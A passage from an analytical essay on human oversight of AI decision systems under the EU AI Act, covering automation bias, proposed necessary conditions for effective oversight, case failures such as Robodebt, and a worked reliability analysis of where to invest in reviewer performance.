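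A provider could also overcomply, for instance by designing a system that constantly warns that its output may be wrong. The resulting false overrides would harm the deployer and the people whose cases are decided. For the earlier reviewer with a 2% false override rate, the break-even error rate was 4%. If the constant warnings doubled the false overrides and caught no more errors, the break-even rate would rise to about 8%.

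Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, examine time stamps for signs of inattention. The correct decision may also be disputed. They discuss a hiring system whose provider treats a group's selection rate as fair if it is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the ratio is 75%, below that threshold. An overseer who lets this result stand may have deferred to the machine, or may have looked at the candidates and found the selection fair.

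The Act exempts certain systems from the high-risk category, and therefore from Article 14, if their providers judge that they pose no significant risk. These include some systems that only support a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can turn such support into a decision, but the exemption does not account for this bias.

Some of these cases may fall under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions about people. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the automated result had decisively determined the final decision, even if a person had the formal power to decide otherwise. An office could therefore meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

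Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and that this should bind both providers and deployers. This would help with questions that research has answered, such as whether to rely on warnings, but much less with setting a minimum time per file, because the experiments offer almost no basis for one.

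### Lists of necessary conditions

Other researchers have tried to say what effective oversight consists of. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what results from it.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
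- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone who is exhausted or numbed by boredom may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

The argument for these conditions is mostly conceptual. To avert a risk reliably, a person needs an available action, the knowledge to choose it, the ability to perform it and the will to perform it. Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

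The AI Act has two gaps when compared with the list. Fitting intentions have no direct equivalent in Article 14, although the threat of fines gives organisations a reason to encourage them. Article 14(4) covers the interpretation of a system's output but does not mention its input, which the judges using COMPAS did not know.

A list of jointly necessary conditions is closer to a set of cut-offs than to the weakest-link rule. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees and that "effective" means effective enough for the context. They don't say whether an overseer with excellent knowledge and barely adequate self-control is as effective as one who is barely adequate in both.

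Their list also leaves considerable room for compensation within each condition. They sort 16 factors by the conditions each usually helps or hinders, and 14 of them affect epistemic access. Domain expertise, training and an understandable system all improve it, so an expert may know enough even if the system is hard to understand. A law can require epistemic access only indirectly, through things such as training and interpretable output, which can partly replace one another. Time pressure can weaken both epistemic access and causal power, so a law that ignores it may undermine both conditions.

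The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted these conditions a year later. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls them necessary and discusses the working conditions that the AI Act's two articles omit. It asks organisations to provide enough time for review, stable contracts, training on real system failures, external audits and, for critical decisions, a second reviewer. These are recommendations, since the document does not offer a legal interpretation.

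Many of the examples given by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) are failures. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups, and advisers had the authority to change the result. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes, so we can't tell from this case which of the missing conditions was necessary. It is easier to isolate one missing condition in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices but followed targets that rewarded volume. If so, two strong conditions did not make up for a third that was missing.

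Even Robodebt is only one failure, with no comparison office that had the same staff but different targets. To show that a condition is necessary, researchers would have to look for oversight that succeeds without it and fail to find any. The EDPS also cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. These results suggest that intentions matter but don't test it, because the reported comparison varied the AI system and not the intentions.

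*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework, builds on the same four conditions but breaks them down differently. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice and correctly interpret it. For intervention, the overseer must be able to act and a suitable action must be feasible. The framework lists time and resources among the organisational factors.

It also measures effectiveness by the reduction in harm, so an experiment could test whether the conditions are necessary. This is an advantage over Sterz and colleagues' definition, under which an overseer who lacks one of the four conditions is ineffective regardless of any change in harm.

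Nobody has answered that question yet. The framework's contributors tried a planning template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In hiring, the template revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This suggests that it helps people notice problems, but the contributors did not measure errors or harm. They write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". The lists of conditions may be plausible, but none of the three publications provides evidence that its conditions are necessary.

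### Rules for the check and rules for its result

Hondrich and Ruschemeier object to the legal distinction between fully automated decisions, which EU law largely prohibits, and partly automated ones, which it regulates much less. They consider the risks comparable. For partly automated decisions, they briefly suggest several levels of review, assessment of systems before use, staff rotation, rights for the people affected, easier rules of proof, and substantive requirements similar to those of Article 22 of the GDPR.

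These suggestions do not set a minimum for each of their three factors, even though the weakest-link claim would most directly support doing so. The practice requirements for pilots and reactor operators are closer to such minimums. Easier rules of proof would still address the problem that it is hard to show automation bias affected a particular decision.

A legislator who doesn't know how the factors combine could also regulate the result. Airports already have a suitable tool, Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a way of keeping overseers alert. It inserts pictures of fictional weapons into luggage X-rays at unpredictable times and tells the screeners whether they found them. Records of these tests also give an estimate of the detection rate, and a law could require that rate to stay above some level, whatever mix of software, skill and time produces it. The law would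 also have to limit false overrides, because a screener could find every weapon by stopping every bag. This approach suits errors that an organisation can plant convincingly, but it is much less useful for decisions without an agreed right answer, such as the hiring example.

### Which stage to improve

An organisation that has to raise its detection rate still needs to decide which stage of the check to spend money on. In the staged model, the success rates were 0.8 for looking, 0.9 for having the evidence, 0.7 for recognising the error and 0.95 for acting, which gave a detection rate of 0.48. Raising recognition from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts the detection rate to 0.55, while raising action from 0.95 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.50.

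That difference arises partly because the first improvement is twice as large. Birnbaum importance, a measure that the statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum introduced in the late 1960s, allows a fairer comparison. It is the rate at which the reliability of the whole rises as one part's reliability rises. In a series arrangement, it is the product of the other parts' reliabilities. For recognition it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.68, so each extra percentage point of recognition adds 0.68 points to the detection rate. For action it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.50.

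The weakest stage in a series always has the highest importance, because a stage's importance is the product of the other stages' reliabilities, and that product is largest when the lowest value is left out. In a parallel arrangement, the strongest stage has the highest importance. If two independent reviewers miss 20% and 40% of errors, 8% get past both. Lowering the weaker reviewer's miss rate by 10 points reduces this to 6%, but lowering the better reviewer's by 10 points reduces it to 4%.

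The money is best spent on the weakest stage of a series if every percentage point of improvement costs the same, but costs are rarely equal. The table uses invented prices and a budget of €10,000, all spent on one stage.

| Stage | Success rate | Birnbaum importance | Cost per point | Points bought | Gain in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | 80% | 0.60 | €1,000 | 10 | 6.0 points |
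| Has the evidence | 90% | 0.53 | €4,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 points |
| Recognises the error | 70% | 0.68 | €2,000 | 5 | 3.4 points |
| Acts | 95% | 0.50 | €2,500 | 4 | 2.0 points |

The best investment is getting people to look more often, even though recognition is the weakest stage. Raising recognition by one percentage point adds only 14% more to the detection rate than raising looking by one point (0.8/0.7 = 1.14), but it costs twice as much. Improving recognition first would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 14% more. The organisation should also check whether people who look more often spoil more correct outputs, an effect the table does not include.

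A legal floor can therefore make the check worse than it needs to be. If a law required every stage to succeed at least 75% of the time, the organisation would have to spend its €10,000 on recognition, and the detection rate would reach 51.3%. Without that law, the organisation could spend the same money on looking and reach 53.9%. If the stages followed the weakest-link rule instead, the floor would raise the detection rate from 70% to 75%, and spending the money on looking would not raise it at all.
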